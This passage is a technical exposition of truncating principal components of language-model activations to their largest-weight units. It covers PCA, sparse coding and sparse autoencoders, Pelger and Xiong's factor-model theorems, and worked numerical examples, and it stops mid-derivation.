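# Truncating Principal Components of Neural Activations to Their Largest-Weight Units

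## Principal components, their units and what truncation does

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many correlated measurements with a few new variables that keep as much of the variation as possible. Karl Pearson introduced it in 1901, and Harold Hotelling developed it independently and named it in the 1930s. Researchers who study neural networks apply it to activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. In 1991, for example, Jeffrey Elman used PCA to follow the internal states of a small recurrent network as it processed sentences word by word (cited in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

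Each principal component is a weighted sum of the original activations, usually with some weight on every one. In a modern network, a single component can therefore mix thousands of activations, which makes it hard to interpret. The obvious remedy is to look only at the few with the largest weights. Pelger and Xiong (2018), in *Interpretable Sparse Proximate Factors for Large Dimensions*, a paper on financial and economic data, observe that practitioners and academics already read components this way. Truncation sets the small weights to zero and treats what remains as a component in its own right. Whether the truncated component can replace the full one depends on the data and on what the component is used for.

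### Units and the activation matrix

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer performs two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token separately, and its standard form computes W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ maps the residual stream to a longer list of numbers, the function σ acts on each number separately (the original transformer used one that sets negative values to zero), and W₂ maps the result back. The MLP's neurons are the entries of the list after σ is applied.

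A unit here is one coordinate of an activation vector, either a neuron inside an MLP or a coordinate of the residual stream. The function σ acts on each neuron separately, but no comparable operation acts on individual residual-stream coordinates. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) repeats the common view that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning no axes that the architecture treats specially.

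To run PCA, a researcher feeds the model many texts, records each token's activation vector at a chosen place in the model, and stacks the vectors as the rows of a matrix X. With N tokens and d units, X has N rows and d columns, and each column holds one unit's values across all the tokens. The researcher then subtracts each column's mean. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) applied PCA to the residual streams of six language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates. Thirty components accounted for between 40% and 90% of the variance.

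That study first scaled every row to length one. Scaling affects the components because PCA follows variance. If one column is multiplied by 100, the leading component becomes almost that column alone. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) left its activations from Google's Gemma 3 4B unscaled, but measured how far the leading component at one layer correlated with the length of the vectors, and ran the PCA again on vectors of equal length as a check. Scaling also matters for truncation. If a single unit has enormous variance, the leading component will lie nearly along it, and truncation will barely change that component, whether or not the unit means anything.

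### Weights, scores and loadings

The covariance matrix of the centred data X is Σ = XᵀX/N. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction v of length one that maximises vᵀΣv, the variance of the data along v. PC2 maximises the same quantity among directions orthogonal to PC1, and each later component does so among directions orthogonal to all earlier ones. These directions are eigenvectors of Σ, so Σv = λv, where the eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe the results as new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. The definition does not require a component to be meaningful. The sign of v is arbitrary, so v and −v are the same component.

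The entries of v are the component weights. (In machine learning "weight" usually means a trained parameter of the network; a component weight is not one.) Multiplying each unit's centred value by its weight and adding up gives the component's score on that input:

t = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v_d x_d

A loading describes the opposite relation, which is how much a unit's activation changes when the score changes. It is the slope from regressing the unit on the score, or the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the score. For a principal component this is λvⱼ/λ = vⱼ, so the loading equals the weight. Some papers, including *A Guide for Sparse PCA* (Guerra-Urzola, Van Deun and colleagues, 2021), instead define the loading as the correlation between unit and score. If every unit has the same variance, this changes only the scale.

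Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun (2023), in *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)*, argue that researchers have largely overlooked that weights and loadings stop coinciding as soon as a method forces zeros into either. Suppose two neurons have nearly identical activations and truncation keeps only one of them. The other now has weight zero, but it still rises and falls with the score almost exactly as the first does, so its loading is nearly as large as before. Many more units therefore generally respond to a truncated component than are used to compute it. For this reason, Pelger and Xiong recompute the loadings after truncating, by regressing every unit on the new scores.

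### Truncation, with an example

The procedure, as Pelger and Xiong set it out, is short:

1. Compute the component from all the units.
2. Rank its weights by absolute value.
3. Keep the m largest, with their signs, and set the rest to zero.
4. Rescale the result to length one.

(The "truncated" singular value decomposition of the textbooks is something else. It discards whole components and leaves the remaining ones with all their units.)

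Here is a direction over eight units, cut to two.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Squared weight | 0.490 | 0.360 | 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| After truncation | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared weights add up to one, and the two weights kept after truncation contribute 0.85, which is called the energy kept. Its square root, 0.92, is the cosine of the angle between the truncated and the full direction, which is about 23 degrees. No other direction that uses only two of the units is closer to the full direction.

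In a flat direction, all eight weights equal 0.35. Any two of them hold a quarter of the energy, so the cosine between the truncated and full directions is 0.5 and the angle is 60 degrees. Keeping a fixed number of units preserves less of a flat direction as the total number of units grows. In a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, ten units of a flat direction give a cosine of 0.05, and reaching 0.92 would take roughly 3,500 of them. How steeply the weights fall off therefore determines how well truncation preserves the direction, and one can calculate this from the weights alone.

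Individual scores can diverge even in the favourable case. On an input whose centred values are (2, 1, −1, 0, 1, 0, 3, −2), the eight-unit direction gives a score of 2.06 and the two-unit version gives 2.17. On (0, 0, 4, 3, 2, 0, 0, 0), the scores are 1.9 and 0. The two-unit version is a good substitute only if inputs like the second, where units 3 to 5 vary without units 1 and 2, are rare, and the weights alone are not enough to determine how common they are.

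Orthogonal components may no longer be orthogonal after truncation. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) are orthogonal, but keeping the first two units of each turns both into (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). This case is extreme, since all the weights tie and the choice of units is arbitrary, but partial overlap is common. When Pelger and Xiong have several components, they therefore compute the scores jointly instead of taking separate weighted sums. They use the truncated directions as the columns of a matrix W and compute XW(WᵀW)⁻¹, which corrects for the overlap as long as no truncated direction is a linear combination of the others. Guerra-Urzola and colleagues also repeat a long-standing warning from statistics that a different set of units may approximate the data better than those with the largest weights.

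### What counts as success

The cosine between the truncated and full directions is the most direct test and takes the least compute. It is the right test if the direction itself is of interest, for instance if someone intends to compare it with directions from another method.

Often only the scores matter, and then the natural measure is the correlation between truncated and full scores over many inputs. Pelger and Xiong judge their method by a version of it. For a principal component the two measures have a simple connection, which follows from Σv = λv:

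correlation of scores = cosine × √(variance of full score ÷ variance of truncated score)

No unit-length direction has more variance than PC1, so the correlation between the full and truncated scores is at least as high as the cosine between the two directions, and it can be far higher. For example, if eight units each carry a shared signal of variance 1 plus independent noise of variance 0.25, PC1 weights them all equally. Its scores have variance 8.25, compared with 2.25 when only two units are kept. The cosine is 0.5, but the correlation is 0.96 because two noisy copies of the signal estimate it nearly as well as eight.

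Later components don't have this protection. In the earlier example of two four-unit directions, suppose the flat one is PC1, with variance 9, and the other is PC2, with variance 1. Although PC2 cut to its first two units has a cosine of 0.71 with the full PC2, its scores correlate only 0.32 with those of PC2 and 0.95 with those of PC1, so the truncated component mostly measures PC1.

Neither number measures whether the network uses the direction. Testing that requires an intervention. In activation patching, which Barez and colleagues describe, the researcher runs the network on an input, replaces some activations with reference values (zeros, averages, or values from an altered input), and measures the change in the output. Researchers can also intervene on a direction, either by removing its score from the activation vector or by adding a multiple of the direction, which is called steering.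 By this test, truncation succeeds if intervening along the truncated direction changes the output in the same way as intervening along the full one. A high correlation between the two directions' scores doesn't guarantee this, because the correlation relies on units that vary together in ordinary data, whereas adding the truncated direction changes the kept units without changing the dropped units that usually vary with them.

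The remaining question is whether a person or a model can identify what the component responds to. One quick method, the logit lens, multiplies a direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token predictions, then lists the highest-scoring tokens. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) applied this method in three models to the ten leading components from its work on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. One end of the components gave analytical words such as "reasoning" and "rationale". The other end gave a mix of words of agreement and rare fragments of program code with no evident connection to sycophancy.

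A more thorough method collects texts on which the score is high and asks a judge to name what they share. The result depends on how the texts are found. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write texts that strongly activate a given direction. They tested it on directions built to represent 334 known concepts, and a second model judged which of ten candidate concepts each direction represented. The judge was right 95.8% of the time when given eight of the written texts, but only 61.4% of the time when given the eight highest-scoring passages from a search through ten million tokens of web text. A fair comparison of full and truncated components must therefore use the same method for both.

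Truncating a component to fewer units does not necessarily make its meaning clearer. Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated, which many researchers attribute to superposition, the representation of more features than there are units. A component cut from four thousand such neurons to ten is easier to list but may be no easier to understand.

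### Few units per direction, or few directions per input

Truncation is a simple relative of sparse PCA, a family of methods that search directly for high-variance directions with few nonzero weights. In sparse autoencoders (SAEs), now a standard tool for studying language models, "sparse" instead means that only a few features are active on any given input.

Both kinds of sparsity fit one formula. Approximate each activation vector as a sum of directions multiplied by coefficients, x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K. The set of directions is the dictionary. One can ask for zeros inside the directions, so that each involves few units, or for zeros among the coefficients, so that each input involves few directions. *Structured Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2009) places sparse PCA in this scheme as the case in which the dictionary's elements must be sparse. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009),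 in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, start from the other case, sparse coding, which chooses the dictionary D and the coefficients z to minimise, summed over the data,

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients and λ sets the price of using them. Their typical figures for image patches of 100 pixels are a dictionary of 200 elements, of which any one patch uses about ten. The two demands are compatible: Mairal and colleagues also give a version that keeps the penalty on z and adds a constraint that pushes entries of each direction to zero. (The directions in these formulas rebuild the data, so zeros in them are strictly zeros in the loadings. Truncation puts its zeros in the weights.)

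An SAE is a neural network that does sparse coding on activations. In the form that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give in their primer, it computes

z = ReLU(TopK(E(x − a) + c))

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E turns the activation vector x into a long list of numbers. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values among those k to zero. The decoder D then reconstructs the activation as x̂ from the resulting vector z. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets a, b and c to make the error ‖x − x̂‖² small. Other SAEs omit TopK and add the penalty λ‖z‖₁ to the error, as in sparse coding. A latent consists of an entry of z, which is its activation value on the current input, and the matching column of D, which is its decoder direction. Peng and colleagues note that the best such network does no better than PCA if it has no sparsity, no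 nonlinearity and fewer latents than units.

SAEs usually have many more latents than the layer has units. The one in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* maps 2,560 residual-stream coordinates to 16,384 latents. Barez and colleagues say TopK SAEs usually set k between 32 and 150, so nearly all the latents are zero on any given token. But each latent's decoder direction has an entry for every unit, and the training objective doesn't push those entries towards zero. A principal component cut to ten units has only ten nonzero weights, but its score is nonzero on almost every token.

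## What factor-model theorems prove about keeping the largest weights

The eight-unit example above, with its cosine of 0.5 and its correlation of 0.96, is one case of a general rule. The rule comes from factor models, in which a few hidden variables, the common factors, move all the units at once. With a single factor f, unit j has the value

xⱼ = ℓⱼf + eⱼ

where ℓⱼ is the unit's loading and eⱼ is noise that belongs to that unit alone. Suppose for now that the noise has the same variance σ_e² in every unit and is independent from one unit to the next. Let σ_f² be the variance of f, and let s = σ_f/σ_e be the ratio of the two standard deviations.

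### Why scores can survive when the direction does not

The covariance matrix of such data is σ_f²ℓℓᵀ + σ_e²I, and its leading eigenvector is the loading vector scaled to length one. PC1's weights are therefore proportional to the loadings, and truncation keeps the units with the largest |ℓⱼ|. If S is the sum of the squared loadings over the kept units and L is the sum over all units, truncation keeps a fraction S/L of the energy, and the cosine between the truncated and full directions is √(S/L).

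The score behaves differently. After rescaling to length one, each kept unit has weight ℓⱼ/√S, so the truncated score is

t = √S · f + noise of variance σ_e²

The squared weights add up to one, so the combined noise has the variance of a single unit's noise, however many units contribute. The part due to f has variance Sσ_f². Dividing the second variance by the total gives

squared correlation of t with f = Ss² / (1 + Ss²)

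With one kept unit, this is the formula that Pelger and Xiong use to motivate their method. The cosine depends on the kept units' share of the squared loadings, while the correlation depends on the absolute amount they hold, which can be large in a wide layer even when the share is small.

Gaussian weights make a natural benchmark, because a direction chosen at random in a space with many dimensions has nearly Gaussian weights. Keep the top fraction p of units, and let c be the cut-off that a standard normal variable exceeds in absolute value with probability p. Integrating z² over the two tails gives

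energy kept = p + 2cφ(c)

where φ is the normal density. For the top 1%, c is 2.58 and φ(c) is 0.0145, so the energy is 0.01 + 2 × 2.58 × 0.0145, or about 8%. That is eight times what a flat direction would keep, but it still leaves an angle of 73 degrees to the full direction.

In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, standard normal loadings and s² = 0.01, the factor accounts for about 1% of the variance, and a typical unit's correlation with it is only 0.1.

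| Units kept | Energy kept | Cosine with full direction | Correlation with f | Correlation with full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (1%) | 8% | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 205 (5%) | 28% | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 410 (10%) | 44% | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 4,096 (all) | 100% | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |

For the 1% cut, which keeps the 41 units with the largest weights, S is about 346, so Ss² is 3.46 and the squared correlation is 3.46/4.46, giving a correlation of about 0.88. If the 41 units were picked at random instead, S would be near 41 and the correlation would be about 0.54.

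At a correlation of 0.88, noise from the 41 units still makes up 22% of the truncated score's variance, compared with 2% for the full score. Someone who collects the highest-scoring texts will therefore pick some of them for reasons unrelated to f.

The correlation with f also depends on the width of the layer. In a layer of 128 units with the same loadings and s², the top 10% have the same cosine as before, 0.66, but their correlation with f drops to 0.60. The full component's correlation with f is only 0.75.

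The number of units a component needs depends steeply on its strength. A correlation of 0.95 with f requires Ss² of about 9.3. In the 4,096-unit example, this requirement works out as follows.

| Factor's share of the variance | Units needed for a correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 9% | about 8 |
| 1% | about 150 |
| 0.3% | about 1,100 |
| 0.1% | out of reach: all 4,096 units give 0.90 |

These figures use the true loadings and independent noise, so they describe a favourable case.

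### The method and its assumptions

In real data there may be several factors, the noise may be correlated, and the loadings are unknown. Pelger and Xiong prove results for this setting in a manuscript of April 2019, whose numbering of theorems is the one used below. (They write N for the number of units and T for the number of observations. Here d is the number of units and N the number of tokens, as before.)

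They run PCA, truncate each component to its m largest weights, and regress the data on the truncated weights to get the scores, which they call proximate factors. They then regress every unit on those scores to get the loadings.

The true loadings need not contain any zeros, so every unit may respond to every factor. The value of m stays fixed as the number of units grows.

The first assumption is that the factors are pervasive, meaning that the average squared loading approaches a positive value as the layer widens. A feature that affects only 50 units, however wide the layer, is not pervasive. With several factors, no factor's loadings may be a linear combination of the others'. The factors themselves must keep varying, and none may be an exact linear combination of the rest.

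The loadings must also be independent of the factors and the noise. For example, units with large loadings can't be systematically noisier than the others. The equation is also linear, so a neuron that responds to f only above some threshold doesn't fit it exactly.

The third requirement is weakly correlated noise. For each unit, the absolute covariances between its noise and that of every other unit must sum to less than a fixed constant, however many units there are. Neighbouring observations may be only weakly related, and the noise must be nearly uncorrelated with the factors. Omitting a common factor would violate this requirement, because the noise would then be correlated across a large part of the layer. Pelger and Xiong's proofs also assume a consistent estimate of the number of factors and technical conditions such as finite fourth moments for the factors and loadings and finite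 eighth moments for the noise.

Truncation ranks estimated weights, so a single unit with a badly overestimated weight could push its way into the selection. It isn't enough for the estimates to be right on average. Theorem 1 deals with this by bounding the worst error over all units, which shrinks at the rate

1/√d + d^(1/4)/√N

With 4,096 units and a million tokens, the two terms are 0.016 and 0.008. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in front of them, so these are orders of magnitude, not error bars. They still indicate that the number of tokens is unlikely to be the bottleneck if the assumptions hold, since activations are easy to collect.

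However, more tokens do not remove the noise from the truncated scores. Full PCA averages the noise over more units as the layer grows, but a score built from m units contains the noise of those m units on every input. Pelger and Xiong therefore call proximate factors inconsistent in general. Propositions 1 and 2 and Theorems 3 to 5 concern how large the resulting error can be.

### A lower bound for one factor

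The bound follows from the score formula with two changes. The first allows for correlated noise, and σ_e² now stands for the largest noise variance. For a given set of m units, Pelger and Xiong divide the noise covariance of each ordered pair by σ_e², square the ratios, add them and take the square root. They define h(m) as the largest result over all sets of m units. The noise variance of the truncated score is at most (1 + h(m))σ_e².

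If the noise is independent across units, h(m) is zero. If all m units share the same noise, h(m) is √(m(m−1)), almost m, and adding units barely helps because each new one has the same error. If each pair among the 41 kept units has a noise correlation of only 0.1, with signs that make the errors add up in the score, the noise variance is five times as large and the correlation with f drops from 0.88 to 0.64. This is the worst case, since with other signs the errors partly cancel. It may be realistic in a network, because the "noise" around one feature consists partly of other features that share its units.

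The second change replaces S by something easier to analyse. Each kept loading is at least as large as the smallest kept one, so S is at least m times the square of the m-th largest loading. To guarantee a squared correlation above some target ρ₀, it is therefore enough that the m-th largest loading exceeds

y_m = √[ (1 + h(m))/m × 1/s² × ρ₀/(1 − ρ₀) ]

Proposition 1 turns this into a probability. Assume the loadings are independent draws from one distribution, and let q be the chance that a single draw exceeds y_m in absolute value. Then, in the limit of many units and many observations, the squared correlation exceeds ρ₀ with at least the probability that m or more of the d loadings exceed y_m:

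1 − Σ (d choose j) qʲ(1 − q)^(d−j), summed over j = 0, …, m − 1

A stronger factor or a wider spread of loadings lowers y_m and improves the bound. Correlated noise and a stricter target worsen the bound.

A larger m averages the noise over more units, but the bound is calculated as if every kept loading were as small as the smallest. In the 4,096-unit example with independent noise, the bound on the correlation is about 0.86 for 41 units, close to the actual 0.88. It rises to 0.965 when a quarter of the units are kept, then falls to 0.95 at half, where the actual correlation is 0.99. This decline comes from the method of proof, since the true correlation in this model never falls as m grows.

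Theorem 3 drops the requirement that the loadings be independent of one another. It uses extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws much as the central limit theorem describes their average. For a high cut-off u, the number of independent loadings above it is approximately Poisson, with some mean τ. The theorem then reads

P( ρ > mσ_f²u² / [(1 + h(m))σ_e² + mσ_f²u²] ) ≥ 1 − e^(−τ) Σ τʲ/j!, summed over j = 0, …, m − 1

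where ρ is the squared correlation. For 41 units out of 4,096, a mean of τ = 52 makes the right-hand side about 95%. The matching cut-off is 2.49, and the correlation is then at least 0.85. Loadings that depend on one another tend to have their extremes in clusters, and a correction for cluster size replaces the simple Poisson sum. The stronger the clustering, the weaker the bound.

In the usual cases, the limiting distribution belongs to the Gumbel family for normal and exponential loadings, the Weibull family for uniform loadings and the Fréchet family for loadings with very heavy tails. The manuscript's exponential example uses the number of units as the centring constant, but it should use the logarithm of that number. Its Fréchet example, with distribution function exp(−1/x), has an infinite mean, so it violates the manuscript's assumption of finite fourth moments.

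Pelger and Xiong propose using the bound to choose m by fixing a probability of 95% and increasing m until the guaranteed correlation is high enough. As an alternative, they propose measuring the correlation between truncated and full scores directly, setting m on one part of the data and checking it on another. Direct measurement seems better for neural networks because fresh activations are easy to obtain and the measurement doesn't depend on any assumption about the loadings.

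### What happens as the layer grows

Proposition 2 shows that the squared correlation exceeds ρ₀ with probability approaching one as the layer grows, provided that single loadings can exceed y_m. If the loadings have no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, this holds for every target ρ₀ below one, so a fixed number of units recovers the factor perfectly in the limit. Noise in a few units never averages out, but the largest loadings grow with the layer, so the signal in the selected units eventually becomes much larger than their noise.

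The correlation can approach its limit very slowly as the number of units grows. With 41 units kept, Gaussian loadings and s² = 0.01 as before, it is 0.88 for a layer of 4,096 units, 0.94 for a million and 0.96 for a billion. The largest of d Gaussian loadings grows only like √(2 log d), so a layer would need more than 10^400 units for a single unit to reach a correlation of 0.975. The limit shows what kind of distribution helps, but it is of little use for predicting the correlation in layers of realistic width when the factor is weak.

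If the noise is independent and no loading exceeds b in absolute value, keeping a fixed number m of units can't bring the correlation to 1, however wide the layer is. S is at most mb², so the squared correlation is at most mb²s²/(1 + mb²s²). For loadings spread uniformly between −√3 and √3, which have the same variance as standard normal ones, keeping 41 units gives a correlation of 0.74 in a layer of 4,096 units or any wider layer. Keeping a fixed percentage of the units instead lets S grow with the layer, and the top 10% of those uniform loadings already give 0.96 with 4,096 units.

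Under the conditions of Proposition 2, the truncated direction becomes orthogonal to the full one even though the correlation of the scores approaches one. With finite fourth moments, the largest of d loadings grows no faster than d^(1/4), as Pelger and Xiong show in an appendix to a later draft. For any fixed m, the m largest squared loadings therefore add up to at most order √d, while the sum of all d squared loadings grows in proportion to d. The share of energy in those m units shrinks to zero, and so does the cosine between the two directions.

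Pelger and Xiong write that unbounded loadings can count as approximately sparse after rescaling. For Gaussian loadings, this is a loose use of "sparse", since almost all of the squared weight lies outside the selected units. A high score correlation is not evidence that the original component was concentrated in few units.

### Getting the full loadings back

The fourth step of the method recovers much of what truncation discards. Regress a dropped unit on the truncated score, and the slope is

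ℓⱼ × √S σ_f² / (Sσ_f² + σ_e²)

The second part is the same for every dropped unit, so the slopes are in the right proportions. Noise in the score shrinks all the slopes by the same factor, which rescaling removes.

The kept units are the exception. A kept unit's own noise is also part of the score, and this inflates its slope by the factor 1 + 1/(Ss²). For the 1% cut that is 29%. Only 41 of the 4,096 slopes have this error, however, and the cosine between the recovered and the true loadings is 0.997, up from 0.29 for the truncated weights. (This assumes enough tokens to estimate the slopes precisely.)

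Theorem 2 is the general version. For any fixed m that satisfies a rank condition, the recovered loadings span the same space as the true ones in the limit of many units and observations. The noise averages out because each slope is an average over many observations, even when the score includes few units. The theorem doesn't guarantee that each individual loading is correct. A finite number may stay wrong, as those of the kept units do here, because they make up a vanishing share of the loading vector as it grows. With several factors, the rank condition requires the kept units to respond to all the factors in a non-redundant way, so it fails if two components keep the same units with the same weights.

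The recovery works because regressing every unit on the score multiplies the truncated direction by the covariance matrix, up to scale. This is one step of power iteration, which finds a leading eigenvector by repeated multiplication. In the example, the leading eigenvalue is 42 times the others, so one step removes nearly all of the error. In a related remark, Pelger and Xiong say that under their assumptions, one step of an estimation method that alternates between factors and loadings is enough for consistent loadings.

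The recovered vector is more useful for comparing directions or steering a model along one. But its loadings are spread over all 4,096 units again, so it is no sparser than the original principal component.

### Several factors

With K factors, the data do not determine the individual factors. One can mix the factors with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the loadings, and every xⱼ stays the same. PCA picks one version by insisting on uncorrelated scores and orthogonal directions. Comparing truncated scores with true factors one by one may therefore penalise a harmless difference in mixing, and Pelger and Xiong use the generalized correlation instead:

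ρ = tr[ (FᵀF)⁻¹(FᵀF̃)(F̃ᵀF̃)⁻¹(F̃ᵀF) ]

The columns of F are the true factors, and the columns of F̃ are the truncated scores. The generalized correlation compares them using K pairs, each made of one combination of true factors and one combination of truncated scores. The first pair has the strongest possible correlation, and each later pair has the strongest correlation possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. The generalized correlation is the sum of the K squared correlations. It ranges from 0 to K and equals K when the truncated scores contain exactly the same information as the factors.

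A perfect generalized correlation doesn't mean that each truncated component matches its original. In the earlier example, the directions are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), with variances 9 and 1. If we keep units 1 and 2 for PC1 but break the tie differently for PC2 and keep units 3 and 4, the two truncated scores together determine both original components exactly, so the generalized correlation is 2 out of 2. But the truncated PC2 correlates only 0.32 with PC2 and −0.95 with PC1, so an analyst who labels it as PC2 is mostly describing PC1 with its sign reversed. A high generalized correlation supports using truncated scores together, for instance as inputs to a regression, but an analyst who wants to name the components one at a time should also check the individual correlations.

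Theorem 4 extends the one-factor bound. It assumes that the largest loadings of different factors occur independently, so that in a large layer the truncated directions almost never share a unit. The guaranteed value of ρ is then

K − (1 + h(m))σ_e²/(mγ²) × Σ 1/(D_k u_k²), summed over the K factors

Here D_k is the strength of factor k, and u_k is a cut-off that the factor's m-th largest loading exceeds with known probability. A separate noise term is subtracted for each factor, and this term is largest for weak factors.

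The number γ, between 0 and 1, accounts for units that respond to more than one factor. It is a chosen threshold for the smallest singular value of a matrix B, which has ones on its diagonal. Each off-diagonal entry compares how strongly the units kept for one factor respond to another factor, scaled by the square root of the two factors' relative strength. If the units kept for each factor respond only to that factor, B is the identity matrix and its smallest singular value is 1. In the four-unit example this value is 0.61, and dividing by its square makes the noise term 2.7 times as large. The theorem also subtracts the probability that the smallest singular value falls below γ.

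For independent Gaussian loadings, the correction vanishes in the limit because the largest loadings grow relative to typical ones. At realistic widths, it can still matter for a weak factor beside a strong one. In the 4,096-unit example, adding a second factor that accounts for about half of the variance, with its own independent Gaussian loadings, typically lowers the truncated score's correlation with the weak factor from 0.88 to about 0.80. The 41 units kept for the weak factor also respond to the strong one, some positively and some negatively, and these responses only partly cancel. In the model, the full component uses all the units, so the strong factor's contributions cancel almost completely.

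### Rotating before truncating

Since any mixture of the factors fits equally well, we can look for one that truncates better. In the four-unit example, the sum and difference of the two directions, each rescaled, are (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71). Keeping two units of each loses nothing. However, these new directions are not principal components, because their scores have equal variance and correlate at 0.8.

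Psychologists have long used this idea. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, rotates the factors so that each has a few large entries and many small ones. Rohe and Zeng (2022) describe an objection made by Charles Spearman and others, that the choice of rotation seems arbitrary because the factors appear to be rotationally invariant. The objection is right if the loadings are independent Gaussians with equal variance, because every rotation then gives loadings with the same distribution, and none is sparser in expectation. Rotation can help only when the loadings have some other structure.

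Theorem 5 covers rotation before truncation, assuming approximate non-overlap. This condition requires that, after rotation, each factor has at least m units whose loadings on every other factor are smaller than c times their loading on the given factor. The method keeps the m units with the largest loadings among these, so it may skip a unit with a larger loading that also responds to another factor. A small c keeps the factors well separated but leaves fewer units to choose from, with weaker signals.

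The condition is very strict. For two factors, c must be below 0.35. For ten, it must be below 0.045, so a unit with a loading of 3 on one factor needs loadings below about 0.13 on all nine others. With independent Gaussian loadings, the chance of this is about two in a billion for any such unit, and a layer of 4,096 units would almost certainly contain none. The theorem therefore applies to data that a rotation can make nearly sparse, a much narrower class than in the earlier theorems. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In practice, Pelger and Xiong prefer to truncate the ordinary components and report that this works well on their data. They say that a formal bound for rotating afterwards would need very strong assumptions.

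### Changes up to publication, and related work

The paper appeared in the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* in 2022. In a July 2020 draft, Pelger and Xiong had already moved the worst-case error bound to an appendix and replaced Theorem 5 with a remark that their results hold for any full-rank rotation of the loadings. The draft's new multi-factor theorem also allows truncated directions to share units, but it requires a second correction for the noise those directions then have in common.

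The most useful addition for neural networks concerns units with unequal noise. For a single kept unit with noise standard deviation σⱼ, the squared correlation with the factor is

1 / (1 + 1/[σ_f²(ℓⱼ/σⱼ)²])

so the best unit has the largest loading relative to its noise. If σ_f is 1, a unit with loading 3 and noise 3 correlates 0.71 with the factor, while a unit with loading 2 and noise 1 correlates 0.89. Ordinary truncation would prefer the first. The weighted version divides each unit by an estimate of its noise standard deviation, and only then runs PCA and truncates. According to Proposition 4 of the 2020 draft, this never lowers the guaranteed correlation in the one-factor case. With several factors the comparison is open, because the weighting also changes how the kept units of different factors overlap. Weighting by the full noise covariance matrix would be more efficient in theory,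 but the draft calls its estimation empirically unstable in large dimensions and recommends the standard deviations alone. The notes to the published article by Pelger and Xiong confirm that it retains the weighted method.

The 2020 draft also allows a different m for each component. Its bound subtracts a term proportional to 1/(m_k D_k u_k²) for each component k, so a component with a tenth of the variance needs at least ten times as many units for the same guarantee. In practice it needs more, because each further unit has a smaller loading than the last. Keeping only ten units in every component will therefore distort the later, lower-variance ones most.

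All these results assume that a unit's loading is the same on every observation. In a note in the published version of their paper, Pelger and Xiong consider loadings that change with an observed variable, such as a switch between two economic regimes. They suggest combining truncation with existing models of such changes, but leave the guarantees to future work. The theorems therefore don't cover the analogous case in a language model, such as a neuron that responds to a feature in program code but not in prose.

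When factors are very weak, PCA may estimate their weights too poorly for the ranking to be reliable. In *Test Assets and Weak Factors*, Giglio, Xiu and Zhang reverse the order of the steps for financial data by selecting assets first, then estimating a principal component from the selected ones, and repeating. They find that this procedure outperforms ordinary PCA when factors are weak, both in theory and in finite samples. But the selection is supervised, which means it uses a known target to decide which assets are relevant. A researcher who runs PCA on activations to discover unknown features has no such target.

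## What sparse PCA theory says about truncation

When noise is independent and equally strong in every unit, as in the simplest factor model above, the units with the largest weights are the best to keep. In 1995, Jorge Cadima and Ian Jolliffe showed that ranking by weight can select a very poor subset on other data. Jolliffe (2002) describes two of their cases in a textbook on PCA.

The data record how much groups of French families spent in a year on seven types of food. PC2 has weights of 0.58 on bread, 0.41 on vegetables and 0.63 on milk, and the other four weights are at most 0.24 in absolute value. The three large weights account for 90% of the sum of squared weights, so the cosine between the truncated and full directions is 0.95. But the correlation between the truncated and full scores is only 0.77.

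The formula that links cosine and correlation explains the gap. For the correlation to be this low, the truncated score must have about 1.5 times the variance of PC2. Only PC1 has more variance than PC2, so the excess must come from PC1. The four small weights in the full component help cancel PC1, and truncation removes them.

The same three foods can approximate PC2 much better with different weights. Regressing PC2's scores on them gives weights of 0.55 for bread, −0.27 for vegetables and 0.73 for milk, which reverses the sign for vegetables and raises the correlation with PC2's scores to 0.96.

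Truncation fails differently on PC3. Keeping the four largest weights gives a correlation of 0.77, and refitting those four raises it to 0.98. But after refitting, bread has a weight of only −0.06, although its original weight in PC3 is the second largest. The best set of three foods leaves bread out and still reaches a correlation of 0.975.

### Why a small weight does not make a unit unimportant

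Let S be the set of kept units, v_S their weights in the full component and Σ_S their covariance matrix. The weights that best predict the full score from these units, and the squared correlation they achieve, are

best weights = λ Σ_S⁻¹ v_S

squared correlation = λ v_Sᵀ Σ_S⁻¹ v_S

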